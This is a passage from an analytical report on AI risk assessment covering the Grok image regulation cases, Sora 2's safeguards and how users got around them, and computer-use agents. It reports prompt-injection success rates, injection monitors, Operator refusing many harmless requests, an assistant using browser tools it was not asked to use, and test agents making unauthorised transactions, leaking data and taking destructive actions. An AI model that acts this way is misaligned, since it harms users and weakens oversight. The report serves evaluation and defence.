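Governments reacted within days. France opened an investigation on 2 January, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, and California's attorney general began an investigation of xAI on 14 January. The two cases most relevant to risk assessment are in the EU and the UK, and neither had produced a decision by early December.

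The European Commission opened its case on 26 January. According to its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of putting Grok's functions on the platform, and whether X submitted the ad hoc report before deploying them. The Commission said the risks "seem to have materialised", which is an allegation rather than a finding.

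If the Commission proves its case, X will have breached Articles 34, 35 and 42 of the DSA, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. On 3 December, more than ten months after the case began, Vergnolle still treated the outcome as undecided. She also described the US administration as putting intense pressure on Europe to enforce the DSA less.

The EU fined X €120 million in late 2025 for other breaches, before the Grok investigation began. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reported that the EU accepted X's proposed measures to correct those breaches in July 2026. That decision did not resolve any of the questions about Grok.

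Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened its investigation on 12 January. According to a timeline kept by Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, Ofcom determined in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, then announced an audit of Grok on X using accounts Ofcom controlled. The audit was due to run in February and March, about when Fontana and colleagues were collecting their data.

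On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its investigation to concentrate on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had found that unverified accounts could sometimes reach age-restricted pornography on X, which it said was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X changed its systems in response, and Ofcom set aside the duties concerning children's access to harmful content without making findings on them. The case still covers X's duty to assess the risk of illegal content.

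Ofcom has not issued a provisional notice that X broke the law, which it would have to do before any final decision. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In October, Ofcom said it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

After X introduced restrictions in January, a Reuters investigation found that Grok still generated sexualised images of people even when the user stated that those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The article also reports that Ofcom disclosed new restrictions on Grok in October, but gives no details of them.

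X's public replies have mostly been about its safeguards and its users' conduct, and the company did not respond to the Times's questions about the images. When Fontana and colleagues applied in late 2025 for the data access that the DSA offers researchers, X refused, which made independent checking harder. They then collected public posts through accounts created for the purpose, which they say probably broke X's rules.

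### New bans on sexual images of real people

The clearest legal consequence is a new prohibition in the EU's AI Act, which applies to AI systems as products. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act did not include it. The Council, which represents the member states, added a ban in March 2026, and the European Parliament included its own version, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an analysis by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The sequence strongly suggests that the Grok case prompted the ban, although the Council aimed its text at "nudifier" apps, which existed well before the case.

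The ban covers non-consensual sexual and intimate images and child sexual abuse material. It forbids companies to put a system on the EU market for the purpose of making such content, or without reasonable safety measures to prevent it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). The safety requirement matters for a general chatbot, whose developer can truthfully say that it did not build the product to undress people. The provisions took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

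A system without reasonable safeguards breaks this rule even if nothing about the product has changed, whereas the duties in the DSA and the Online Safety Act depend on a company recognising that a change is significant. How much the rule covers will depend on the meaning of "intimate" and "reasonable". Cuatrecasas notes that altering existing material does not count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of a person's intimate parts nor changes the nature of a sexual act. Regulators will have to decide whether the rule covers a picture of a clothed woman whom Grok has moved into a suggestive pose.

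Older laws have the same problem. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent. But *intimate* usually means nude in the Act, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, so it may not cover many of the bikini pictures. In the UK, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

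Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another prohibition when it had not yet enforced the DSA against X. That objection is fair for the Grok account on X, because existing law already required X to assess and reduce the risk. But the new ban also applies to Grok's own app and website, where sexual images remained available in January after X had restricted the public account.

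## Video: Sora 2 and the evidence on whether video persuades more than text

On 30 September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that generates video with matching dialogue, sound effects and background noise. The company launched it with a social app, also called Sora, where people could watch and rework one another's clips. Users could also put themselves and their friends into the videos, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *Sora 2 is here* (2025).

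Other companies already offered video with sound. Google's Veo 3 had generated synchronised audio since May 2025, as *OpenAI's Sora 2 lets users insert themselves into AI videos with sound* points out. Sound allows a fake to include invented speech. If a fake clip shows a councillor taking an envelope of cash, viewers of a silent version have to guess what she is saying, while a version with sound can have her ask for a specific sum.

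The Sora app also let users insert real people into videos, through a feature first called cameo and later characters. A user made a short video and audio recording in the app, which OpenAI used to verify the person's identity and capture their face and voice. Sora 2 could then place that person in any scene. OpenAI had worked to stop GPT-4o from speaking in a user's voice, but in Sora it offered voice copying as a feature, with consent as the main safeguard.

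### Safeguards at launch

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) lists the use of people's likenesses without consent and misleading videos as new risks, though OpenAI's *Sora System Card* for the first, silent version had already listed both. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), the company made its rules for Sora stricter than those for images because of Sora's realism, motion and sound.

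At launch, users could not upload videos or realistic photographs of people. OpenAI also tried to block depictions of public figures and of anyone else who had not made a cameo. People who had made one chose who could use it and could withdraw permission later. They could also see every video that included them, even other users' unpublished drafts. By contrast, three months later X's edit button let people alter photographs of strangers, who could not opt out.

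Filters checked the prompt, then the finished video's frames, a description of the scene and a transcript of the sound. To test them, OpenAI ran thousands of adversarial prompts through a version of Sora 2 that did not refuse requests, then measured how much unsafe material the filters blocked and how much acceptable material they allowed.

| Category | Unsafe content blocked | Acceptable content allowed |
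|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 99.1% |
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 97.0% |

These rates resemble those for GPT-4o's images, where the filters alone gave safe results for 95.5% of the red teamers' prompts. The prompts differed, so this is only a rough sign that the filters worked about as well on video as on images. OpenAI does not say how often the released model generated unsafe videos, so readers cannot work out how many would have reached users.

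The tests provide little evidence on the two risks OpenAI had singled out. They cover the use of a person's likeness only in sexual content and, apart from prohibited political persuasion, have no category for fraud, impersonation or fake news reports. Like GPT-4o's, the audio check relied on transcripts, so it could not detect an imitated voice.

The Sora 2 system card reports no tests for severe risks such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Leaving out cyberattack tests is easy to defend, for the same reason as with images. The case for leaving out biology tests is less clear, because a video of a laboratory technique might teach a novice more than a diagram would. When OpenAI released Images 2.0 seven months later, it had an expert check diagrams for biological risk.

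OpenAI first released the app only to invited users in the United States and Canada. The app required an iPhone and made ten-second clips, as Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reported. A staged release gives a developer time to find faults while fewer people can exploit them, but this app still had a million downloads in five days.

### Problems after launch

Two weeks after the launch, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, tested whether Sora would turn such claims into video (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025, *OpenAI's Sora*). Its analysts took 20 recent false claims, leaving out those about named public officials, and entered each as a plain statement. If Sora refused, they tried up to two other wordings. Sora made videos for 11 claims at the first attempt and for 16 in total. One video showed a Moldovan election official destroying ballots,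 and another showed a toddler in the custody of US immigration officers.

The 80% success rate is imprecise because the test used only 20 claims. Even if they had been a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be between about 58% and 92%. The test also didn't compare video with text or measure whether anyone believed the results. It does show that someone with no technical skill could quickly obtain false evidence for most of these claims. OpenAI's score of 95.5% for blocking forbidden political persuasion doesn't contradict this, because many fake news reports may fall outside that category.

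Veo 3 had a similar weakness. In June 2025 journalists at Time magazine used it to make realistic clips of invented events, including an election worker shredding ballots. Google launched Veo 3 through its Gemini app and a film-making tool rather than a new social network, so users had to post their clips elsewhere. This was easy to do, and Sora's fakes also reached their largest audiences on other platforms. Rubinson and Chomnalez identified three Sora videos that people had cited as proof that police had pepper-sprayed antifascist protesters. The clips drew millions of views on X, Instagram and TikTok, and many viewers seemed to believe them despite Sora's visible watermark.

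The block on public figures also had gaps. Sora rejected prompts that named Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, but on 10 October it produced a video of a man resembling him when the analysts asked for "Ukraine's wartime chief". The same prompt no longer worked five days later, so OpenAI may have closed that gap. The open model Janus-Pro had failed in a similar way when researchers used an unfamiliar name for a forbidden subject.

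Users also generated videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his permission. He alerted his union, SAG-AFTRA, which said that OpenAI apologised and promised stronger safeguards, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*. OpenAI's policy had required consent from the start, but OpenAI had failed to enforce it.

The policy itself was weak for people who had died. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that his daughter, Bernice King, called demeaning. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* that OpenAI stopped such videos and let representatives of other dead public figures request the same. OpenAI therefore required living people to opt in but left the families of the dead to opt out. It was unclear who would count as a public or historical figure.

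The film studios' trade association made a separate complaint about copyright, saying that videos copying its members' films and characters had spread widely on Sora and other networks, MPR News (2025) reported. Other users shared prompts for getting around the restrictions on sexual content. Misinformation researchers made videos of bomb scares and mass shootings despite the ban on promoting violence, according to *The Repost #07* (2025), a newsletter from RMIT, an Australian university.

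### A change to the consent rule, then closure

In March 2026 OpenAI began letting users upload photographs of other people and turn them into videos. Users had to state that the people shown had consented (OpenAI, *Creating with Sora safely*, 2026). OpenAI applied stricter limits to these videos than to those made with characters, and even stricter limits if the photograph showed a child.

The output type stayed the same, but the evidence of consent became much weaker. To create a character, the person depicted had to record themselves on camera, whereas for a photograph OpenAI relied on the word of the uploader, who had a reason to lie. Checking only for new output types would have missed this change, as it would have missed X's edit button. OpenAI published no new test results in its March safety note.

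OpenAI announced the next day that it would close Sora, so the policy had little time to show its effects. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) linked the decision to how much computing power Sora used and to competition in business products. OpenAI told Engadget that the research team would keep working on simulating the physical world to help develop robots (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). Neither article cites safety as the reason for the closure.

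The Sora app and website closed on 26 April 2026. Access for outside developers was due to end on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Google and xAI continued to develop video models, as The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* noted in October.

That report described talks to hand Sora to a start-up that makes AI tools for film production. Its founders include Bill Peebles, who used to lead Sora's research, and the producer Jeffrey Katzenberg. *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the report, adds that the two sides had not settled terms and that it was unclear whether the start-up would receive the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. If it received them, it would need its own safeguards, because many of Sora's protections were filters and account controls outside the model.

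### The same message as video and as text

Much of the concern about Sora assumes that people believe video more readily than text and that video changes their minds more. These are separate claims, since someone may believe that a senator made a speech and still disagree with it.

In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) tested both claims with 7,609 Americans and 72 real video clips. Their first experiment used 48 political advertisements, and their second used 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each message, they randomly assigned participants to watch the clip, read a transcript with descriptions of the visuals, or see nothing. OpenAI's studies of GPT-4o's persuasiveness did not use this design.

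Participants who saw the video or transcript rated how strongly they believed the events had happened. For a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders, for instance, they rated whether he had actually said that public colleges should be free. Everyone, including those who had seen neither, then said whether they agreed with the message. The table gives the results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

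| Outcome | Comparison | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened | Video minus text | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message | Video minus text | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Willingness to share it | Video minus text | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Interest in learning more | Video minus text | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Agreement with the message | Text minus no message | 0.07 | 0.14 |

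If answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.26 to 0.28 means that a randomly chosen viewer would express more belief than a randomly chosen reader about 57% or 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. For agreement with the message, the figure would be only 52% or 53%. The pattern was consistent across topics. The smallest advantage any clip had in belief was larger than the largest advantage any clip had in persuasion.

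The word "minimal" in the title could mislead, though, because the political advertisements had a small effect as video, but about twice the effect of text. Reading a transcript moved opinion by 0.07 compared with seeing nothing, and video added another 0.08. With the COVID-19 clips, video had roughly 1.8 times the effect of text. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that a transcript is a dull form of writing, so a good article might narrow the gap.

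Because the researchers chose what each person saw, the experiments also could not test whether video attracts a larger audience than text. MIT News quoted David Rand, one of the researchers, as saying that video might catch more people's attention in a news feed and so reach more of them without being more persuasive. Later work by his co-author gives this idea mixed support. In her doctoral dissertation, Wittenberg (2023) found that political videos on Facebook tended to attract more interest than written news articles, but that people showed no consistent preference for video when they could choose what to watch or read in an experiment.

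The dissertation, which includes eight experiments with more than 20,000 US adults, confirms that video's advantage over text is larger for belief than for persuasion. The changes of opinion produced by both video and text were still measurable several days later. In OpenAI's study of GPT-4o's voice, by contrast, most of the effect on opinion had disappeared after a week.

### Experiments with political deepfakes

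Wittenberg and colleagues used genuine clips, so extra belief in the video was usually justified. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) tested whether people also believe fake videos more than fake text. The researchers invented scandals about Senator Elizabeth Warren and showed them to Americans as deepfake videos, audio recordings or written headlines. Their two experiments had more than 5,700 participants in total.

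Nearly half of those who saw the deepfake believed that the scandal had happened, but false reports in text and audio convinced people at similar rates. In a second task, participants tried to separate real political videos from fakes. Party loyalty strongly affected how well they judged the real videos, but not the fake ones.

Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about video in *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes Across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*. They ran five experiments in which 2,215 people judged whether speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump were real or fabricated. Participants did better when they could see and hear the speaker than when they had only a transcript, and they relied more on how the politician spoke than on what he said.

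These results are more consistent than they first appear. Moving pictures and sound carry more detail, which makes a genuine recording more convincing but also gives viewers more chances to notice flaws in a fake. In the deepfakes of the time, those flaws may have cancelled out video's usual credibility.

All of these experiments predate Sora 2, and better generators remove the flaws that helped viewers spot fakes. Groh and colleagues already found that the same fakes were harder to detect with the best synthetic voices then available than with voice actors. Their finding that video helps people detect fakes is therefore the least likely to hold for current models. The small effect on political opinion is more likely to hold because it doesn't depend on flaws. Even a real video persuaded people only slightly more than its transcript. To settle this, researchers would need to repeat the fake-scandal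 experiment with a current generator and the same claims in text.

Chatbots, like human viewers, often fail to detect Sora videos. NewsGuard also showed Sora videos of 20 false claims to three chatbots, including ChatGPT, which comes from the same developer as Sora. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that Grok failed to recognise the videos as AI-generated in 95% of tests, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%.

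### Small average effects and large individual harms

The harm from a fake video often falls on one person, so the average change in an audience's opinions can miss it. Suppose someone posts a fake clip of a teacher shouting abuse at a pupil. A thousand strangers may watch it and barely change their views about schools, but the teacher can still lose her job if the head of her school believes it.

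Small differences in average persuasion can also matter for fraud, because a criminal needs very few successes. If a written message deceives 100 people in a million and a video version deceives 200, the number of victims doubles, but the average level of belief rises by only a hundredth of a percentage point. A survey experiment with several thousand participants could not detect a difference that small.

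In a fraud against the engineering company Arup in early 2024, a video call overcame the doubts an employee had about a written message. The employee, who worked in Hong Kong, received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer, and suspected a scam. He then joined a video call with what looked and sounded like several colleagues, all of them fake, and transferred about $25 million. Hong Kong police said the criminals had added AI-generated voices to pre-recorded footage, so the pictures were only part of the deception. One case can't show how often this happens, but a study of political advertisements isn't designed to find this kind of effect.

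Videos can harm people even when nobody is deceived. Viewers of the King videos presumably knew that he had died in 1968, and his daughter's complaint was about disrespect. Fake sexual videos are another example. Studies of belief and persuasion don't measure these harms, and controls over the use of people's likenesses matter much more.

### Dismissing true recordings as fake

Convincing fakes may also help people deny things they really did. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes* (2019). As the public learns that anyone can fabricate a video, a politician caught on camera can claim the recording is fake. The politician only has to make some people unsure, which can happen without anyone making a fake.

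People do try to dismiss recordings as AI fakes. In 2023, during a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers argued that recorded statements by Elon Musk about the company's driving software might be deepfakes. The judge rejected the argument and called it deeply troubling. In September 2025, President Trump suggested that a video of someone throwing a bag from a White House window was AI-generated, although his press office had already indicated that it was real. These cases do not show that the defence works.

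Some evidence suggests that fakes create doubt. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed 2,005 people in the UK versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The deceptive versions were more likely to leave viewers uncertain than to mislead them, and uncertain viewers had less trust in news on social media. They did not test whether that distrust made anyone reject a true recording.

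In five experiments reported in *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) presented more than 15,000 Americans with real political scandals, then had them read a denial in which the politician called the story misinformation. The denial won back some support among participants who had only read about the scandal, but it was largely ineffective among those who had watched a video of it. It did not lower participants' general trust in the media.

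This is the best evidence against the argument as it applies to video, but it comes from a time when most people had good reason to think video was hard to fake. If that belief protected the recordings, the protection should weaken as people see more convincing fakes. It may last longer where people have other reasons to trust a recording, such as several witnesses filming the same event from different angles.

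Labels and watermarks can expose a fake, but a genuine recording from an ordinary phone usually has no mark to prove it is real. Laws that require labels on synthetic media, such as the EU's, have the same limit. Tests of detection tools should include real videos as well as fakes, because a tool that wrongly flags real footage would give seemingly independent support to someone who falsely claims it is fake.

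## Actions: from answering questions to operating a computer

A text chatbot can explain how to cancel a hotel booking, while a system that operates a computer can open the hotel's website, find the booking and cancel it. The system's output is a series of clicks, keystrokes and commands, which take effect as soon as software runs them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a test version of this ability in October 2024, and OpenAI followed with Operator in January 2025.

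### Output type or affordance

A model that operates a computer still produces text. To send an email, it writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and gives details such as the recipient and the message. Ordinary software then carries out the call. Clicks work similarly. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, Claude looks at a screenshot, counts how many pixels the cursor has to move, and gives the command to move it.

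A model's words can operate a computer only if someone connects software that carries them out. This is the main reason to treat action as an affordance rather than an output type. Anthropic took roughly this view in 2024, when it said that computer use mainly made it easier for models to apply skills they already had.

The boundary is also hard to draw. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes asking a Claude coding assistant to find the cause of a stray scrollbar, then leaving his desk. When he came back, it was opening browser windows on his computer, although he had not told it to use any browser tools. The assistant did no harm, but it had reached his browser using only typed commands.

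*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) calls text and tool calls "distinct output modalities". Someone can filter or ignore a harmful paragraph, but a forbidden tool call may do irreversible damage as soon as it runs. A model's skill can also depend on the form of its output. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that Operator created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, compared with 86% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on. OpenAI attributed the lower rate to Operator's "visual input and cursor output modalities", because Operator often misread long strings of characters on the screen.

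Whether clicks count as a new output type or as an affordance matters when a rule requires a new assessment for each new output type. If they count as an output type, a developer must reassess a chatbot when first connecting it to a browser. If they count as an affordance, the developer must reassess it only if another rule covers tools or access.

Even if clicks count as a new output type, a rule based on output type would call for a new assessment only once, when the model first gains the ability to click. A developer could later give the model access to people's email or a company's servers without changing its output type, and that access could enable far more harm than the ability to click did at first. A rule based on tools and access would cover these changes. The EU's Code of Practice lists tool use and the control of physical systems as separate matters to consider.

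### Anthropic's early release

Anthropic added computer use to an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had trained the model on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access. The model scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. The next-best model of its kind scored 7.7%, and people usually score 70% to 75%. While Anthropic's staff were recording demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped one recording and lost the footage. During another, it left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

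Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorts models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. The company assessed whether computer use increased the severe risks the policy covers and kept the model at level 2. The AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)* adds that the US and British governments' AI safety institutes tested the model before release.

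Anthropic also argued for releasing computer use early. Future models might need level 3 or 4 safeguards, and computer use could make their risks worse. Anthropic thought it better for developers to find the problems while mistakes would still do little harm than to introduce computer use in a much more dangerous model.

This is a good argument for learning from a weak model, but it also means the assessment stays valid only for a limited time. If computer use gives a model more ways to apply its skills, its risk grows whenever those skills improve, even if it gets no better at clicking. Anthropic therefore had to repeat the assessment for later models. The margin was wide in 2024, when Claude completed about 15% of ordinary computer tasks, but by March 2025 the model behind Operator scored 38.1% on the same test.

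Anthropic mostly advised developers to limit what Claude could access and do. In a model card passage quoted by Willison (2024), the company recommended running Claude on a separate virtual machine, restricting its access to sensitive data and websites, and keeping a person involved in sensitive tasks. With a US election approaching, Anthropic also steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and using government websites.

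### Operator's tests of harmful requests

Operator used a web browser to do tasks such as ordering groceries or booking a table. OpenAI organised its tests by the source of the problem, which could be a user who asks for something harmful, a model that makes a mistake, or a website designed to take control of the model.

| Risk or safeguard | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit activities | Harmful tasks | 97% refused |
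| Forbidden purchases | Transactions in regulated goods | 97% refused |
| Privacy | Searches for sensitive personal data | 100% refused |
| High-stakes tasks, such as banking | Synthetic requests | 94% refused |
| Mistakes | 100 ordinary tasks, no safeguards | 13 errors |
| Confirmations | 607 tasks in 20 categories | Asked in 92% of cases where it should |
| Hostile instructions on screen | 31 scenarios | 23% succeeded, down from 62% without safeguards |
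| Monitor for hostile instructions | 77 attacks | 99% caught |

Operator's caution also led it to refuse many harmless requests. On OpenAI's standard refusal tests for ChatGPT, it avoided unsafe answers every time, as GPT-4o did, but it complied with only 55% of the harmless requests, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. OpenAI said it had deliberately made the first release cautious. It did not report how often Operator wrongly refused computer tasks, such as legitimate purchases or searches.

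Testing an AI system's actions can itself cause harm, which rarely happens when testers ask a chatbot for text. OpenAI told its outside red teamers to avoid tasks that might do real damage, and some of them built mock websites, databases and emails instead. The company acknowledged that the testers' findings might therefore miss the worst risks.

### Mistakes that nobody reads first

When a system sends an email to the wrong person, the mistake takes effect at once, and an apology can't undo it. Of Operator's 13 errors, users could have reversed eight within a few minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or potentially serious. Operator sent an email to the wrong recipient, twice removed labels from emails in bulk, ordered the wrong item from a food delivery service, and set a medication reminder for the wrong date. The reminder is the most worrying, because the user might not discover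 the mistake until after missing a dose.

With only 100 tasks, the true rate of such errors could plausibly be between about 2% and 11%. OpenAI chose the tasks to resemble what it expected people to request, so they are a better guide to ordinary use than prompts designed to make a model fail.

OpenAI's main safeguard was to have Operator ask the user before finalising an action, which the company says reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. Willison (2025) published part of Operator's instructions, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger had obtained. Under these instructions, Operator had to ask before the last step of any task with outside effects, such as a purchase or a deletion, but not before intermediate steps such as adding an item to a basket.

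Requiring confirmation restores some of the protection of text output, because the user can again read something before the system acts. But the user needs enough information to judge the action. In one of OpenAI's examples, Operator reports that it has selected all the emails under a label and requests confirmation before deleting them. If it has selected the wrong emails, a user who trusts the summary will approve deleting them.

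The 92% figure measures how often Operator asked for approval when it should have, not how often people caught an error. People who receive many requests may start approving them without reading them. On some websites, including email services, OpenAI added a "watch mode" that paused Operator when the user became inactive or left the page. This kept the user at the screen but removed much of the convenience of handing over the task.

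### Hostile instructions on web pages

A web page or email can contain instructions for an AI system to do something its user doesn't want, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. A chatbot that follows such instructions may give a false answer, but a system with access to the user's accounts may also forward private messages or spend money.

OpenAI tested Operator on 31 attack scenarios that had worked against earlier versions. Without safeguards, 62% succeeded. Written instructions to the model reduced this to 47%, and the rate for the final model was 23%. After a manual review, OpenAI considered only one of the remaining cases truly concerning, and the separate monitor caught it.

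The monitor checked the screen and paused Operator if it detected a possible attack. It wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about 0.3%. OpenAI had raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in one day, after red teamers found new attacks. A developer can evidently fix such a filter quickly, but the 79% figure is probably a better guide to how well it would detect attacks not yet discovered.

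The same model's results can differ greatly between settings. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced that last figure only to 57.1%. Both settings involve actions, so a single safety score for "action" would have hidden the difference.

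Defences against prompt injection improved greatly during 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Zero successes in 129 trials would still be consistent with a true success rate of 2% or 3%.

### Severe risks and later changes to Operator

OpenAI repeated two of GPT-4o's tests for severe risks, both of which computer use could plausibly affect. One covered biological threats, and the other covered a model's ability to acquire resources and run copies of AI systems. OpenAI carried over the earlier ratings for persuasion and cyberattacks.

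Operator succeeded in 1% of the biology tasks. It logged in to a DNA supplier's website and reached the upload page every time, but struggled to read long sequences from the screen. In the autonomy tests, it signed up with a cloud provider to rent computing power in 60% of attempts, or 80% with more detailed instructions, but did badly at editing code. OpenAI rated the biological and autonomy risks as low.

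These results depended on how clumsily the system worked when it had to look at the screen and move a cursor. OpenAI soon gave it other ways to work, and changed Operator or its successor three times in the following six months.

| Date | Change | New output type | New tools or access | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator launches | Yes, if actions count | Yes | Yes |
| March 2025 | Selected developers can use the model outside a browser | No | Yes | No |
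| May 2025 | A version of o3 replaces the GPT-4o-based model | No | No | Yes |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent adds a command line and links to other apps | No | Yes | Yes |

A rule based only on output types would have called for a new assessment only in January. OpenAI still published new safety information with each release. For the March release, its red teamers concentrated on the risks added by letting developers rewrite the model's instructions and run it directly on a computer's operating system, where a successful prompt injection could do more damage.

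In May, OpenAI (2025) kept the same layers of protection when it moved Operator to o3, one of its reasoning models. OpenAI wrote in the system card that taking actions in the real world brought "novel risks compared to o3", so it did not consider its earlier assessment of o3 sufficient.

The July change was the most directly relevant to the low ratings. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a system that combined Operator's browser, a terminal for running code, and connections to services such as Google Drive. A model with a terminal no longer has to read a password or a line of code from a picture of the screen and retype it, so Operator's failures were poor evidence of what its successor could do.

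### Testing computer use in 2026

By 2026 OpenAI was testing whether models asked for confirmation and whether they destroyed other people's work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives Sol, the largest model in that family, a score of 0.98 for confirming financial transactions and 0.99 for confirming high-stakes messages. In another test, Sol had to complete a task without overwriting changes a user had made in the meantime. It scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, but only 0.44 for both avoiding them and completing the task correctly. The combined score is more informative because a model can avoid damage by achieving little.

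OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a harder test. The company placed models in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, web browsing and sales software. It made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but left a safe way to complete every task. It ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, the written rules on when a model must stop and ask.

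| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside messages | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
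| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Without the confirmation policy, Astra did much better than Sol. Users get the policy by default, and it narrows the gap because it more than halved Sol's overall rate but made little difference to Astra's. The policy didn't measurably reduce Astra's leaks of private data, possibly because a model can disclose something without recognising that it has reached a step that needs approval.

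The two cards also show that a confirmation score depends heavily on the test. Sol scored 0.98 for confirming financial transactions in July, but in September's simulated workplaces it still made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 7.4%, even with a confirmation policy. The tests measure different things, but a developer who had only the July result might have thought the problem was nearly solved. OpenAI designed the September tasks to provoke failures, so their rates do not predict how often failures occur in everyday work.

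Astra also resisted prompt injection better than Sol. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Anthropic also includes computer-use tests in its system cards, and reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused malicious computer-use requests about as often as its other recent models.

The capabilities of models that operate computers have changed more than the kinds of actions they take. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level in its framework. The company said that "with the right tools and access" Astra could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's definition of the risk therefore includes the tools and access a model has, as well as its capability.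 Whenever Astra is used with tools, the company now monitors it for signs that it is acting against its users' or developers' intentions.

### The same request in chat and with tools

None of these tests shows whether a model that refuses a request in conversation will also refuse to act on it. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared five open models' behavior in chat and with tools. They wrote harmful and harmless requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, then gave each model a chat version of each request and a matching version with tools that could, for example, start a bank transfer, retrieve a patient's record or change a student's grade.

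A program checked every tool call for violations of fixed rules, such as skipping a required approval. The researchers did not execute the calls, so they measured what each model tried to do. Each model received 384 harmful requests in both versions. The last column below is calculated from the rates Gupta and colleagues published.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after refusing in chat | Unsafe call after not refusing in chat |
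|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Every model made fewer unsafe calls for requests it had refused in chat, so the refusals carried over to some extent. But the effect was weak, especially for Qwen, which attempted a forbidden action for half the requests it had refused. Qwen and Llama refused at almost the same rate in chat, yet Qwen's rate of unsafe calls after a refusal was more than twice Llama's.

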